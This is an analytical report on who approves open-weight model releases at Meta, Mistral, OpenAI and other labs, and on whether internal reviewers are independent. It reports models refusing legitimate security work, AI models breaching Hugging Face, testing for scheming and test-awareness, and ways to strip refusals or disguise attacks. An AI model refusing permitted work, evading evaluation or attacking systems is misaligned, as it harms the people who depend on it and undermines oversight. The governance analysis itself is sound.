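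The announcement also does not name who approved the release. If the April rules on authority still applied, Wang probably had to approve a successor to the model he had ruled out. By then Zuckerberg had made open weights central to the company's public position, and Meta had promised this particular model. The evidence may have persuaded Wang, he may have agreed with the strategy all along and objected only to the first version, or he may have given way, and the public statements are consistent with all three explanations.

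### Muse Wonder stays closed

Meta launched Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, three days before it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta trained them at its new Prometheus data centre, on larger base models than the Spark series, and reports that Muse Wonder Full does better on unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Spark 1.3 would predict. If a model generalises well beyond what its developers trained it to do, a fixed set of tests is more likely to miss something it can do, which makes testing before an open release harder.

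Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, citing Wang's reasons as security and performance. Security is a recognised reason under the framework, but performance is more ambiguous. Wang may have meant that a more capable model is more dangerous, or that Meta can run such a large model better on its own servers. The reason could also be commercial, since a company that sells access to its best model has an incentive not to give it away.

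By mid-October, Meta was selling its newest models and giving away version 1.2, which was already behind both Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder when its weights came out. During such a delay, a developer can see how people misuse the hosted version, and defenders can prepare for the open one. The delay also protects sales of the best model, so the order of the releases does not show how much weight Meta gave to safety.

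## Who decides at Mistral and other open-weight developers

OpenAI and Meta have each disclosed which office approves a release. Mistral has released open weights since 2023 but does not appear to have named any person or body that approves its releases. Its executives explain releases to the press, and the company has described some of its tests, but it has not said who weighs the results or what result would stop a release. Mistral may still have a review process that it has not described.

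### Mistral's releases before Large 4

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. Nolan (2026) writes in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company has published open models since its first one.

That first model, Mistral 7B, came out in September 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence. In the announcement, Mistral warned that the version trained to follow instructions had no moderation mechanism and asked other developers to help make the model respect guardrails. *Mistral 7B* (2023), a technical paper published in October, included a small safety test. The model declined all 175 unsafe requests when given a system prompt (a standing instruction placed ahead of the user's message) that told it to avoid harmful content. But whoever runs an open model also writes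 the system prompt, so the test shows what a well-meaning business could achieve and provides little evidence about misuse.

Mistral took a similar approach to Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. It reported the model's results on social bias tests and warned that, without a prompt to restrain it, the model would follow whatever instructions it received. The company was open about how little protection these models had, but it does not seem to have published any test of whether they could help with a serious attack. Models were much weaker then, and the question was less urgent.

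Mistral withheld the weights of the first Mistral Large (February 2024) and of Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025). In May 2024, it published the weights of a coding model, Codestral, under a new licence that ruled out commercial use. Mistral therefore decides model by model whether to publish weights and on what terms. These decisions look commercial, because the company sold access to the models it withheld and does not seem to have called them dangerous.

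Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* covers Medium 3 and is part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers score developers on what they disclose about a model. Mistral scored zero on all of the first 26 indicators, which concern training data and computing power. The assessors quote a Mistral help page stating that the company does not communicate about its training datasets. One indicator covers how the developer processed its data before training, and Mistral's zero on it means that outsiders can't tell whether the company filtered out hazardous material for Medium 3.

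### The framework Mistral promised in Seoul

In May 2024, Mistral and fifteen other companies made voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which was held in France in February 2025.

Mistral missed the deadline. In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list maintained by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, still included Mistral among the signatories that had not published a framework. No title in Mistral's own list of announcements, which runs to late August 2026, mentions one. The company could have put a framework elsewhere on its website without announcing it, but it would have had good reason to announce that it had kept a public promise.

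The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades leading AI companies on safety, ranked Mistral last and gave failing grades to Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek. Such an index depends heavily on what companies disclose, so a company that publishes little tends to score badly even if it does more internally.

Mistral's *Child abuse prevention* commits the company to principles for developing, deploying and maintaining its models in ways that prevent child sexual abuse. The principles, which the child-protection group Thorn helped draw up in 2024, include evaluating models for child safety before releasing them. This seems to be the closest Mistral has come to a public rule requiring tests before release, and it covers only one kind of harm.

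### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

Mistral also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act. In its list of signatories, the European Commission (2025) notes that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It notes no such limit for Mistral, which therefore accepted that chapter along with the others.

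The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises the chapter's measures relevant to release decisions. Signatories base "go/no-go decisions" about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. They also define and document who is responsible for those risks at every level of the organisation, including who oversees them and provides assurance. If Mistral follows these measures, it has written down who is responsible for the risks of a release, though the Code does not generally oblige it to publish its framework in full.

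These duties apply only to models with systemic risk, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* explains. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. On its governance website, Mistral classes both versions of its previous flagship, Large 3, as a "General Purpose AI Model" and does not mention systemic risk. Mistral may have concluded that Large 3 was outside the systemic-risk category, or it may use the same broad label for all its models.

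Large 4 was probably over the limit. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and the training took roughly two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. At a precision commonly used for training, each chip can perform up to about 2.5 × 10^15 calculations a second. The most the chips could have done in 60 days is therefore:

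3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 4.9 × 10^25

No developer gets that much computation out of its hardware, but large training runs often achieve a third or more of it, and Mistral needed only about a fifth to pass 10^25. This estimate is rough because the chips may have stood idle for part of the time. If it is right, Mistral should have had a framework under the Code before it released Large 4. The European Commission could ask to see that framework, but the public cannot check whether it exists or what is in it.

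### From the preview of Large 4 to its weights

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Franzen gives the planned date as 27 October. Mistral wrote that in the meantime it was red-teaming the model with cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities, who would use it with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities".

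This was a useful precaution, because testers with reduced moderation would see more of what an attacker could get from the weights. But Mistral has not identified the state authorities or published the red-teamers' findings. According to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company describes the early testers only as governments and enterprises. Stanciuc reports that they asked for more control over how long the model thinks, and that Mistral responded by adding two shorter reasoning modes.

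Mistral announced a date before this testing was complete, which made it harder to postpone the release as OpenAI had postponed gpt-oss. The weights came out on 29 October, two days later than planned. Mistral does not seem to have explained the delay, which was short enough to have been purely technical.

Mistral kept training the model during the preview. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%, so partners who tested it in the first days saw a noticeably weaker coder than the one Mistral released. Safety findings from those days would be reliable evidence about the published weights only if someone repeated the tests on the final version, and Mistral has not said whether anyone did.

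Its hacking ability seems to have changed less. In October's first announcement, Mistral reported 82% on a test in which a model reproduces a real software flaw and then patches it. Stanciuc reports 79% for the released version on what appears to be the same test, CyberGym-E2E. The three-point difference could be chance, but it fits poorly with the "massive improvements" in defensive cybersecurity that Mistral described when it published the weights.

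The company gave one safety result for the final model, which refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, compared with about 95% for the preview. The requests came from three public test sets (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm).

| Model | Malicious hacking requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84% |
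| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

These are Mistral's own measurements, and retraining could bring the figure close to zero, as it did for gpt-oss. Attackers may not need to retrain the model, because much of the work looks the same whether the purpose is attack or defence. Reproducing a flaw requires writing input that triggers it, which is also the first step in exploiting it. Mistral advertises that Large 4 does this work without unnecessary refusals, so an attacker could present the task as routine security testing.

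Mistral also tested Large 4 with cybersecurity vendors in real-world environments, mainly to see how well it reproduces and patches flaws. One participant, the consultancy Booz Allen, reported that the model found vulnerabilities about as reliably as other leading models, at an attractive cost. This is evidence that the model is useful to defenders, but it does not address whether publishing it was safe.

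Mistral does not seem to have published a malicious fine-tuning test of Large 4, or any results on biological and chemical risks. The version with reduced moderation may have partly substituted for such a test in cybersecurity, depending on whether Mistral had removed the model's trained refusals or only switched off separate filters. But it would not have shown how much further training could improve the model. Mistral sells a product, Forge, for that kind of customisation, so it probably has the expertise to find out.

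### Mistral's case for opening a model that can hack

*Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Mistral promotes Large 4 as strong in both offensive and defensive security. Some customers already use it for penetration testing, in which agents attack the customer's own applications to find ways in. Mistral also reported in the preview announcement that the model solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. The model would probably have reached Meta's 75% trigger for harder tests, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the exercises differ and the number of attempts may too.

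Mistral mainly argues that defenders need a model that will not refuse them. It points out that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both closed models, score near zero on the test of reproducing and patching flaws because they decline the task. Attackers jailbreak closed models and get help anyway, so in Mistral's view refusals hinder attackers less than people who follow the rules.

An incident in July 2026 supports the argument. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face's staff first tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work. The team then switched to an open model from Z.ai, Nolan reports.

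The other argument is that open weights protect customers from losing access to a model. Lample told Ortiz that companies cannot afford to depend on a model that "might disappear one day, or might be too limited". In June, a US export-control directive had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare worry most about losing access in this way, and that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access".

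These benefits are real, but not all of them require publishing the weights to everyone. Mistral had already given vetted partners a less restricted version during the preview. It could also have supplied weights under contract to hospitals, banks and security firms, so that they could keep working if Mistral's service went down. A public release reaches many more defenders, including small organisations and volunteer software maintainers who would never get through a vetting process. It also gives attackers the same access, which Mistral cannot revoke.

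The Hugging Face case also shows the value of having a capable open model, but one was already available. How much Large 4 adds for defenders depends on how much it improves on that model. Part of Stock's answer was that Chinese models might become subject to export controls or might leak a company's secrets, so a European model would be useful even if it were no more capable.

If existing open models are nearly as good as Large 4, the same comparison also lowers the marginal risk of releasing it. Stock called it the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own figures on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which covers finding, reproducing and patching flaws, put it third:

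| Model | Cyber Index score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 51% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% |
| Beam 1.0 | 34% |

Mistral could have used these scores to argue that the release added little to what attackers could already download. The claim to have the best model weakens that argument, because a model that was clearly ahead would add more risk. The scores also wouldn't prove the argument, because a low score can reflect refusals that an attacker could remove. GLM-5.3 scored lower than its smaller Flash version, so 36% may understate its ability.

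Cost may slow some attackers. Ortiz notes that Large 4 is too big for a desktop computer, but Mistral also released a compressed version that runs on four high-end Nvidia processors, which a criminal group could rent.

### Thinking Machines Lab's rule for Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab is much less confident than Mistral that openly releasing a strong hacking model would help defenders. In its July 2026 post on Inkling, the lab treats it as uncertain whether society would be safer if open models gave everyone superhuman hacking skills. It concludes that developers should not release weights indiscriminately.

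The company's rule is to choose, at each step, the most open option the evidence supports. It asks whether the model is safe, even with its guardrails removed, and whether the surrounding "ecosystem" is ready, meaning that organisations can patch their systems and catch attacks. If the answers do not yet justify publishing weights, the company can offer monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders. A model it holds back can become safe enough to open later, as defences improve.

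This rule gives the developer options besides publishing or refusing to publish, and a reason to keep learning between stages. But the post doesn't define how much evidence is enough, so two people could apply the rule to the same test results and disagree. OpenAI's and Meta's thresholds also leave room for judgement, but they are more specific.

For Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, the company mainly considered marginal risk. It considered it important but not sufficient to find that the models did not advance dangerous capabilities. Inkling accepts images and audio as well as text and is designed for customisation, so the company also considered whether these features made harmful abilities easier to use. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models focused on test scores and gave less attention to such practical differences.

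The company's internal evaluations covered three areas: dangerous knowledge and skills in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks; a wider range of misuse; and harmful requests that combined different media. The last set, in 17 languages, paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one that looked similar, which helps catch models that refuse anything that sounds alarming. In all three, the company found that its models performed in line with other open-weight models.

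The second kind was testing by the four outside organisations, which each had early access and covered a different subject. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's own rules for the model, while Handshake AI tested how it responded to vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. The third kind was a fine-tuning study designed to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities, which addresses the same problem as OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning.

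On paper, this is a fuller set of tests than Mistral has described for Large 4, and it deals with the main weakness of refusal scores. However, the company wrote the post after the release. It explains its reasoning but does not say who applied the rule, who approved the release, or whether anyone argued for a more restricted one.

### Moonshot, Microsoft and Google

While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement, and the score still rose by 48 points.

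The effect is small, possibly because much of hacking is ordinary programming, which a developer can't remove without spoiling the model for its main uses. Anyone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material. Even so, Moonshot accepted a lower score in a field that Mistral was advertising the same month.

Moonshot launched the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights twelve days later, on 4 November. It does not appear to have described any review in that period or said who approved the release, though it could have used the time to watch for misuse of the hosted version.

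On 15 April 2024, a Microsoft team released the weights of the WizardLM-2 family of models without completing the toxicity testing that the company required. The team had built the largest model on Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. It took the weights down within about a day and explained on X that it had not released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new release process and had missed the test by accident. It promised to complete the test quickly and publish the models again, but does not appear to have done so.

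By then, people had downloaded WizardLM-2 and uploaded copies elsewhere, and the licence on the largest version allowed them to share it. The missed test concerned offensive language, so the consequences were probably minor, but the mistake would have been just as irreversible if the team had skipped a test for biological risk. A named approver helps only if researchers can't publish without that person's approval. Microsoft had a written testing requirement, but apparently nothing prevented researchers from uploading the files before someone confirmed that they had met it.

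The WizardLM-2 case is unusual because the team admitted a failure in its process. Most companies publish only the tests they completed, so outsiders would not normally learn that one was missed. Without the team's explanation, the withdrawal could have looked like a commercial decision or a technical fault.

Google describes a more formal process for its open-weight Gemma models. According to the model card for Gemma 3 (2025), staff outside the development team carry out "assurance evaluations" to inform the release decision. They share only general findings with the developers and withhold the prompts, as Meta does with some of its tests. The results go to Google's Responsibility and Safety Council as part of the release review. Google thus names a body that sees the evidence, which Mistral, Moonshot and Thinking Machines Lab have not done. The card does not make clear whether the council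 approves the release or advises whoever does.

The table compares what each developer has made public. "None" means the company does not appear to have published the information, though it may still have an approver or policy.

| Developer and model | Named approver | Published policy | Pre-release tests described |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Chief executive or a delegate | Preparedness Framework | Malicious fine-tuning in biology and hacking; comparison with open models in biology |
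| Meta, Muse Spark Open | Chief AI Officer, under the April 2026 rules; possibly the Director of Alignment and Risk | Advanced AI Scaling Framework; a later framework applied to this model | Safety evaluation against Meta's thresholds; full report promised later |
| Mistral, Large 4 | None | No framework for severe risks; a child-safety commitment | Red-teaming for hacking with partners and state authorities; refusal tests |
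| Thinking Machines Lab, Inkling | None | Principles in a company post | Internal evaluations; four outside testers; fine-tuning study |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | None | None | Hacking test, after filtering the training data |
| Microsoft, WizardLM-2 | None | None in April 2024; Frontier Governance Framework since | Team missed the required toxicity test |
| Google, Gemma 3 | None; the Responsibility and Safety Council receives the results | Frontier Safety Framework | Assurance evaluations by staff outside the development team |

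## Whether internal reviewers are independent of commercial leadership

A company can name the person who decides on a release and still give that person strong incentives to approve it. Internal reviewers are the employees and bodies within the company that assess a model's risk before release. They are independent of commercial leadership if they can report an unwelcome finding, and have it influence the decision, without risking their jobs, budgets or influence.

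Outsiders can judge the reviewers' independence only indirectly, by checking the conditions that make it more or less likely. These include who appoints, pays and can remove the reviewers, and whether their boss is also responsible for building or selling the model. It also matters whether the reviewers can stop a release or only advise, and whether anyone who overrules them must record it. Finally, reviewers are more likely to be independent if they can reach the board or a regulator without going through the executives whose decisions they are checking.

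The table applies these questions to the two companies' published policies.

| Question | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers? | The leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and its chair | Not stated; the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Who controls their resources? | The leadership | The Chief AI Officer |
| Can they stop a release? | The SAG cannot; a board committee can, since October 2025 | The Director can ask for more tests or safeguards, but the Chief AI Officer can approve without the Director |
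| Is there a record if someone overrules them? | OpenAI documents the SAG's decision and reasoning internally | No promise to record disagreements |
| Can they go directly to the board? | Not described | Not described |
| Can they go directly to a regulator? | Californian law protects some employees who do | The same |

Neither company publishes how it pays its reviewers. Technology companies usually pay senior staff partly in shares, so a reviewer may gain from a successful launch even if nobody pressures them.

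### OpenAI: an advisory group and a research chief

OpenAI's leadership chooses the people who advise it on whether to launch. They serve one-year terms, and the leadership decides whether to renew them, so it can drop an inconvenient adviser without dismissing anyone. Fixed terms can protect a reviewer if nobody can cut them short or if someone other than the leadership decides on renewal. OpenAI says the short terms combine continuity with fresh perspectives, and they may also do that.

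The company's policy also commits the SAG to making its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. This is sensible if two safeguards work equally well and one causes less delay, but it also requires the safety reviewers to consider the launch schedule before the leadership responsible for that schedule has seen their advice.

The SAG's formal route to the board has become less direct. In 2023, Aleksander Madry, who then led OpenAI's Preparedness team, told Bloomberg that his team would report monthly to the new advisory group. According to a copy of the story in The Edge Singapore, the group would send its recommendations to both the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the board. Under the 2025 policy, the recommendations go to the leadership, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports. The committee may learn just as much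 if it asks often, but it has to know what to ask about. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Madry to other research, which shows that the leadership can reassign its main risk assessor as well as the group's members.

OpenAI's safety committee has become more independent. Sam Altman and several other executives belonged to it when OpenAI set it up in May 2024. Altman left that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). OpenAI named four members at the time: Zico Kolter as chair, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. None of them worked for OpenAI. However, the company's leaders brief them on safety evaluations, so they get much of their information from the people whose decisions they oversee.

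A reorganisation at OpenAI in July 2026 brought the staff who test for dangerous capabilities closer to the staff who build the models. WIRED reported on a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving. Glaese reports to Chen, according to the blog post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, so the testers ultimately report to the executive responsible for producing more capable models.

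Chen defended the change in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, saying that safety work should be part of model development and have "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. This is a good argument in the case of open-weight models, because a safety team that first sees a model when it is finished is too late to keep hazardous material out of its training data. But safety teams could take part from the start without reporting to the head of research.

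The SAG is formally separate from this chain of command and can ask for more tests, but it has to judge a model mostly on evidence from people inside the chain, and it may not know about a test they decided not to run.

### Meta: the builder supervises the reviewer

Under Meta's written policy, Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, leads the lab that builds the models, supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, and approves deployment. Meta promises that he will give the Director enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" risk assessment. This is more specific than most such promises, but a Director who thinks the resources are inadequate would have to complain to Wang, who set them.

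The Director's own duties overlap too. The same office runs the risk assessments, writes the preparedness reports and updates the framework that contains the standards. Meta published the current framework, with its example limit of 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour in agents, on the day it launched Muse Spark. Meta reports these rates of harmful actions on what appears to be the same test:

| Model | Harmful actions |
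|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.4% |
| Muse Spark | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% |

Muse Spark scored 2.3 points under Meta's 50% limit, while two of its three rivals took no harmful actions. Meta calls its criteria illustrative and may have chosen the limit long before it had the result, but outsiders cannot rule out that the people who chose it had already seen the score. A reviewer who did not also write the criteria would remove that doubt.

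Meta's reviewers have nevertheless reached inconvenient conclusions. They rated Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, so the company had to add protections before launch. They also published results showing that Muse Spark complied with 26% of requests on AgentHarm, a test of whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewers under heavy pressure to make the model look good would probably have left these figures out. But none of these findings prevented the launch, so they don't show what would happen if one did.

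In the framework's security rules, Meta promises tighter control over who can access the weights of a model rated critical, as far as this is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Meta does not say who decides what is commercially practicable.

### The lines-of-defence model

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". The staff who build and sell a product are responsible for the risks it creates. Separate risk and compliance staff set limits and check that the business keeps to them. Internal auditors examine whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board rather than to the executives they audit. The separation is meant to keep anyone from having the final say on their own work. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, proposes applying the model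 to AI companies.

Meta says it uses a "Lines of Defense" model but does not explain which team belongs to which line. The next table is therefore partly an interpretation.

| Function | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Research and product teams | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| Risk oversight | SAG; safety teams under the research chief; legal and compliance reviews | Director of Alignment and Risk, inside the lab; legal, risk and compliance teams; an internal governance function |
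| Internal audit | None named for model risk | None named for model risk |

Meta fits the model less well than its use of the term suggests. The Director has the most detailed knowledge of a model's dangers but works for the head of the team that builds it, so in practice the Director's office is part of the building function. The internal governance function looks more independent. It periodically reviews Meta's risk management practices, and Meta says it has the access and resources it needs. A periodic review can improve the next decision but comes too late for weights that are already public. Meta also requires a risk review before every launch but doesn't say who runs it. If the governance team does, and can refuse to approve a model, it could be a real check on Wang and the Director.

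OpenAI comes closer to independence at the top because its board committee can halt a release and has no executives on it. Lower down, the separation has weakened since the safety teams moved under the research chief. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a separate body, but its members are company leaders appointed by other company leaders.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes legal and compliance reviews of whether the company's risk management follows the rules, and an assessment of the framework itself at least every 12 months. It names no internal auditor to check, for example, whether the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had seen all the relevant test results. Outside auditors do check OpenAI's information security against recognised standards. OpenAI may have assigned someone to audit model risk without announcing it, since the EU's Code of Practice, which the company follows,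 has signatories decide who provides assurance.

Separating reviewers from commercial leadership on an organisation chart does not guarantee their independence. After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the lines-of-defence system had given banks a false sense of security. It found that responsibilities were blurred and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in revenue. This suggests considering the seniority of an AI company's reviewers as well as their separation from commercial leadership. A risk officer who reports to the board but isn't consulted before a launch may have less influence than one inside the lab.

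### How employees can report concerns

An employee who thinks a review was rushed or ignored may have no formal role in the release decision. Reporting channels matter most then, and their value depends heavily on who receives the report.

Under its planned procedure for anonymous reports, Meta promises to protect employees who act in good faith and to keep them informed of what happens to their report. But every report goes to the two officers as well as the internal governance function. If an employee reports that Wang approved a model improperly, or that the Director left out a bad result, that officer will see the complaint. Anonymity gives less protection if only a few people know the details of a particular biology test. Including the governance function helps because someone other than the two officers will know about the complaint. Meta does not describe what it would do if a complaint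 concerned one of the two officers.

OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its Preparedness Framework, or about how the company applies it, under a separate Raising Concerns Policy. The company promises to track and investigate reports and to take corrective action if they prove correct. It published the policy in October 2024, after a dispute over its exit agreements. Departing employees had risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign terms that forbade them to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped those terms in May 2024. The Preparedness Framework does not specify who would handle a complaint about a decision made by the chief executive.

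California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees at both companies whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses. That exclusion addresses the gap in Meta's published procedure, at least for the quarterly reports.

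Even so, the law is better suited to exposing a bad decision than to preventing one. It provides for fines but gives the attorney general no procedure for halting a release. An employee who learns of a problem a week before the weights go public would have to persuade someone inside the company to wait.

### Evidence of commercial pressure

The most specific complaints about shortened testing concern OpenAI's hosted models. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date, and that staff received invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful.

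In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate the newest models, compared with months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had six months to do so, and that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

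Both explanations could be true. Automation saves time on tests a company already knows how to run, but it helps less with finding dangers nobody has thought to test for. Such dangers matter more for open weights because the developer cannot add safeguards after release. OpenAI's own memo about the 2026 reorganisation also confirms part of the earlier accounts. In it, Chen wrote that the company was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn".

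Competition has also affected the written rules. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI's earlier policy ruled out releasing a model with more than "medium" risk, whereas under the April 2025 version the company might release a far more dangerous one if a rival had already released something similar. Experts disagreed about the changes, and some praised the company for publishing them.

Former employees have said that safety staff lost influence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of very advanced AI were "being increasingly marginalized". He already had concerns about the company's culture, but said the events of November 2023 convinced him. That month, the board dismissed Altman, Altman returned, and three directors focused on safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo said he did not know what was going on behind the scenes, so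 his account is better evidence of how the change felt to safety staff than of what executives intended.

Senior safety staff have continued to leave. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, the former safety team leader Sandhini Agarwal and Joshua Achiam, who once led a team on the company's mission. These departures are ambiguous, because people also leave for better jobs or because they are tired. Whatever the reason, they weaken review because a new or interim head of safety has less standing to oppose a launch than someone who has been through several.

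The timing of the reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team has also drawn attention because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Constantin wrote that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before the offering. She added that no one appeared to have lost a job but that no single team now had an overview of the risks. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team.

The best-known evidence from Meta concerns product reviews in general. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with conditions to meet before launch. The documents showed that Meta was considering automation even in sensitive areas such as AI safety. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still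 review new and complex issues. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta was laying off staff in its risk organisation as automated systems took over some of the work.

An automated decision can be more consistent than a tired reviewer's and isn't subject to career pressure, but it relies on answers from the team that wants to launch. Meta's April 2026 framework has its own process for frontier models, with human decision-makers, so these changes may not have affected the review of Muse Spark Open. They matter more for models outside the framework, such as Muse Glimmer, which probably had to pass only the general launch review.

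In at least one confirmed case, a company bypassed a review. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without first getting approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Kokotajlo described this to The New York Times in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. The model was hosted, so the companies could have ended the test at any time.

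### Evidence of stronger review

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is evidence on the other side. On 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and consultation with experts, the company concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its Astra model, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its policy required.

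Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training for models it intended to deploy and put its largest planned training run on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of its most capable training runs. Internal findings can therefore slow OpenAI's most valuable work. But these measures came shortly after its models had attacked another company, when leaders had their own reasons to be careful. They do not show that reviewers could have won the same concessions from leaders who disagreed with them.

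### What governance ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on governance and accountability, among other subjects. In the latest edition, from summer 2026, Mistral and two other companies received failing grades, while OpenAI and Meta did not. The December 2025 edition gave OpenAI a C+ overall and Meta a D.

These grades are of limited use for judging independence. An overall grade combines governance with subjects such as current harms and information sharing, so a company can raise its grade without changing who reviews a release. The graders also work largely from published documents and companies' survey answers, so they can reward OpenAI for publishing its whistleblowing policy but can't easily find out whether employees trust it.

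### The case for self-assessment

Internal reviewers know the model better than anyone else. They have watched it change during training, they know which data the developer filtered out, and they can test a version that never refuses. They can also work quickly. In the Astra case, OpenAI issued a public warning within a day of reaching its conclusion, and an outside body that first had to negotiate access could hardly have matched that.

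Secrecy is another reason. A thorough biological risk assessment describes how the model could most help an attacker, so it is safer if fewer people have it. Companies also have commercial secrets they don't want to show to anyone who might later work for a competitor.

Companies have reasons to be honest, too. A disaster traced to a model would damage its developer's reputation and invite lawsuits, and California law forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But this incentive is weaker with open weights, because misuse is hard to trace to a particular model, and once people have modified and shared the weights, the developer can plausibly blame someone else. The company is therefore less likely to face consequences for a mistaken open-weight release, even though it cannot undo one.

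### The case against it

Critics of self-assessment object that the people who judge the risk work for a company that gains from the release. OpenAI and Meta both rely on judgement to turn test scores into a rating, and a reviewer who wants a "moderate" rating can reach it without lying, through choices that each seem reasonable, such as stopping elicitation when the scheduled time runs out or treating a borderline score as noise. The benefits of a launch are also immediate and visible inside the company, while most of the harm from a wrong decision would fall on other people, perhaps years later.

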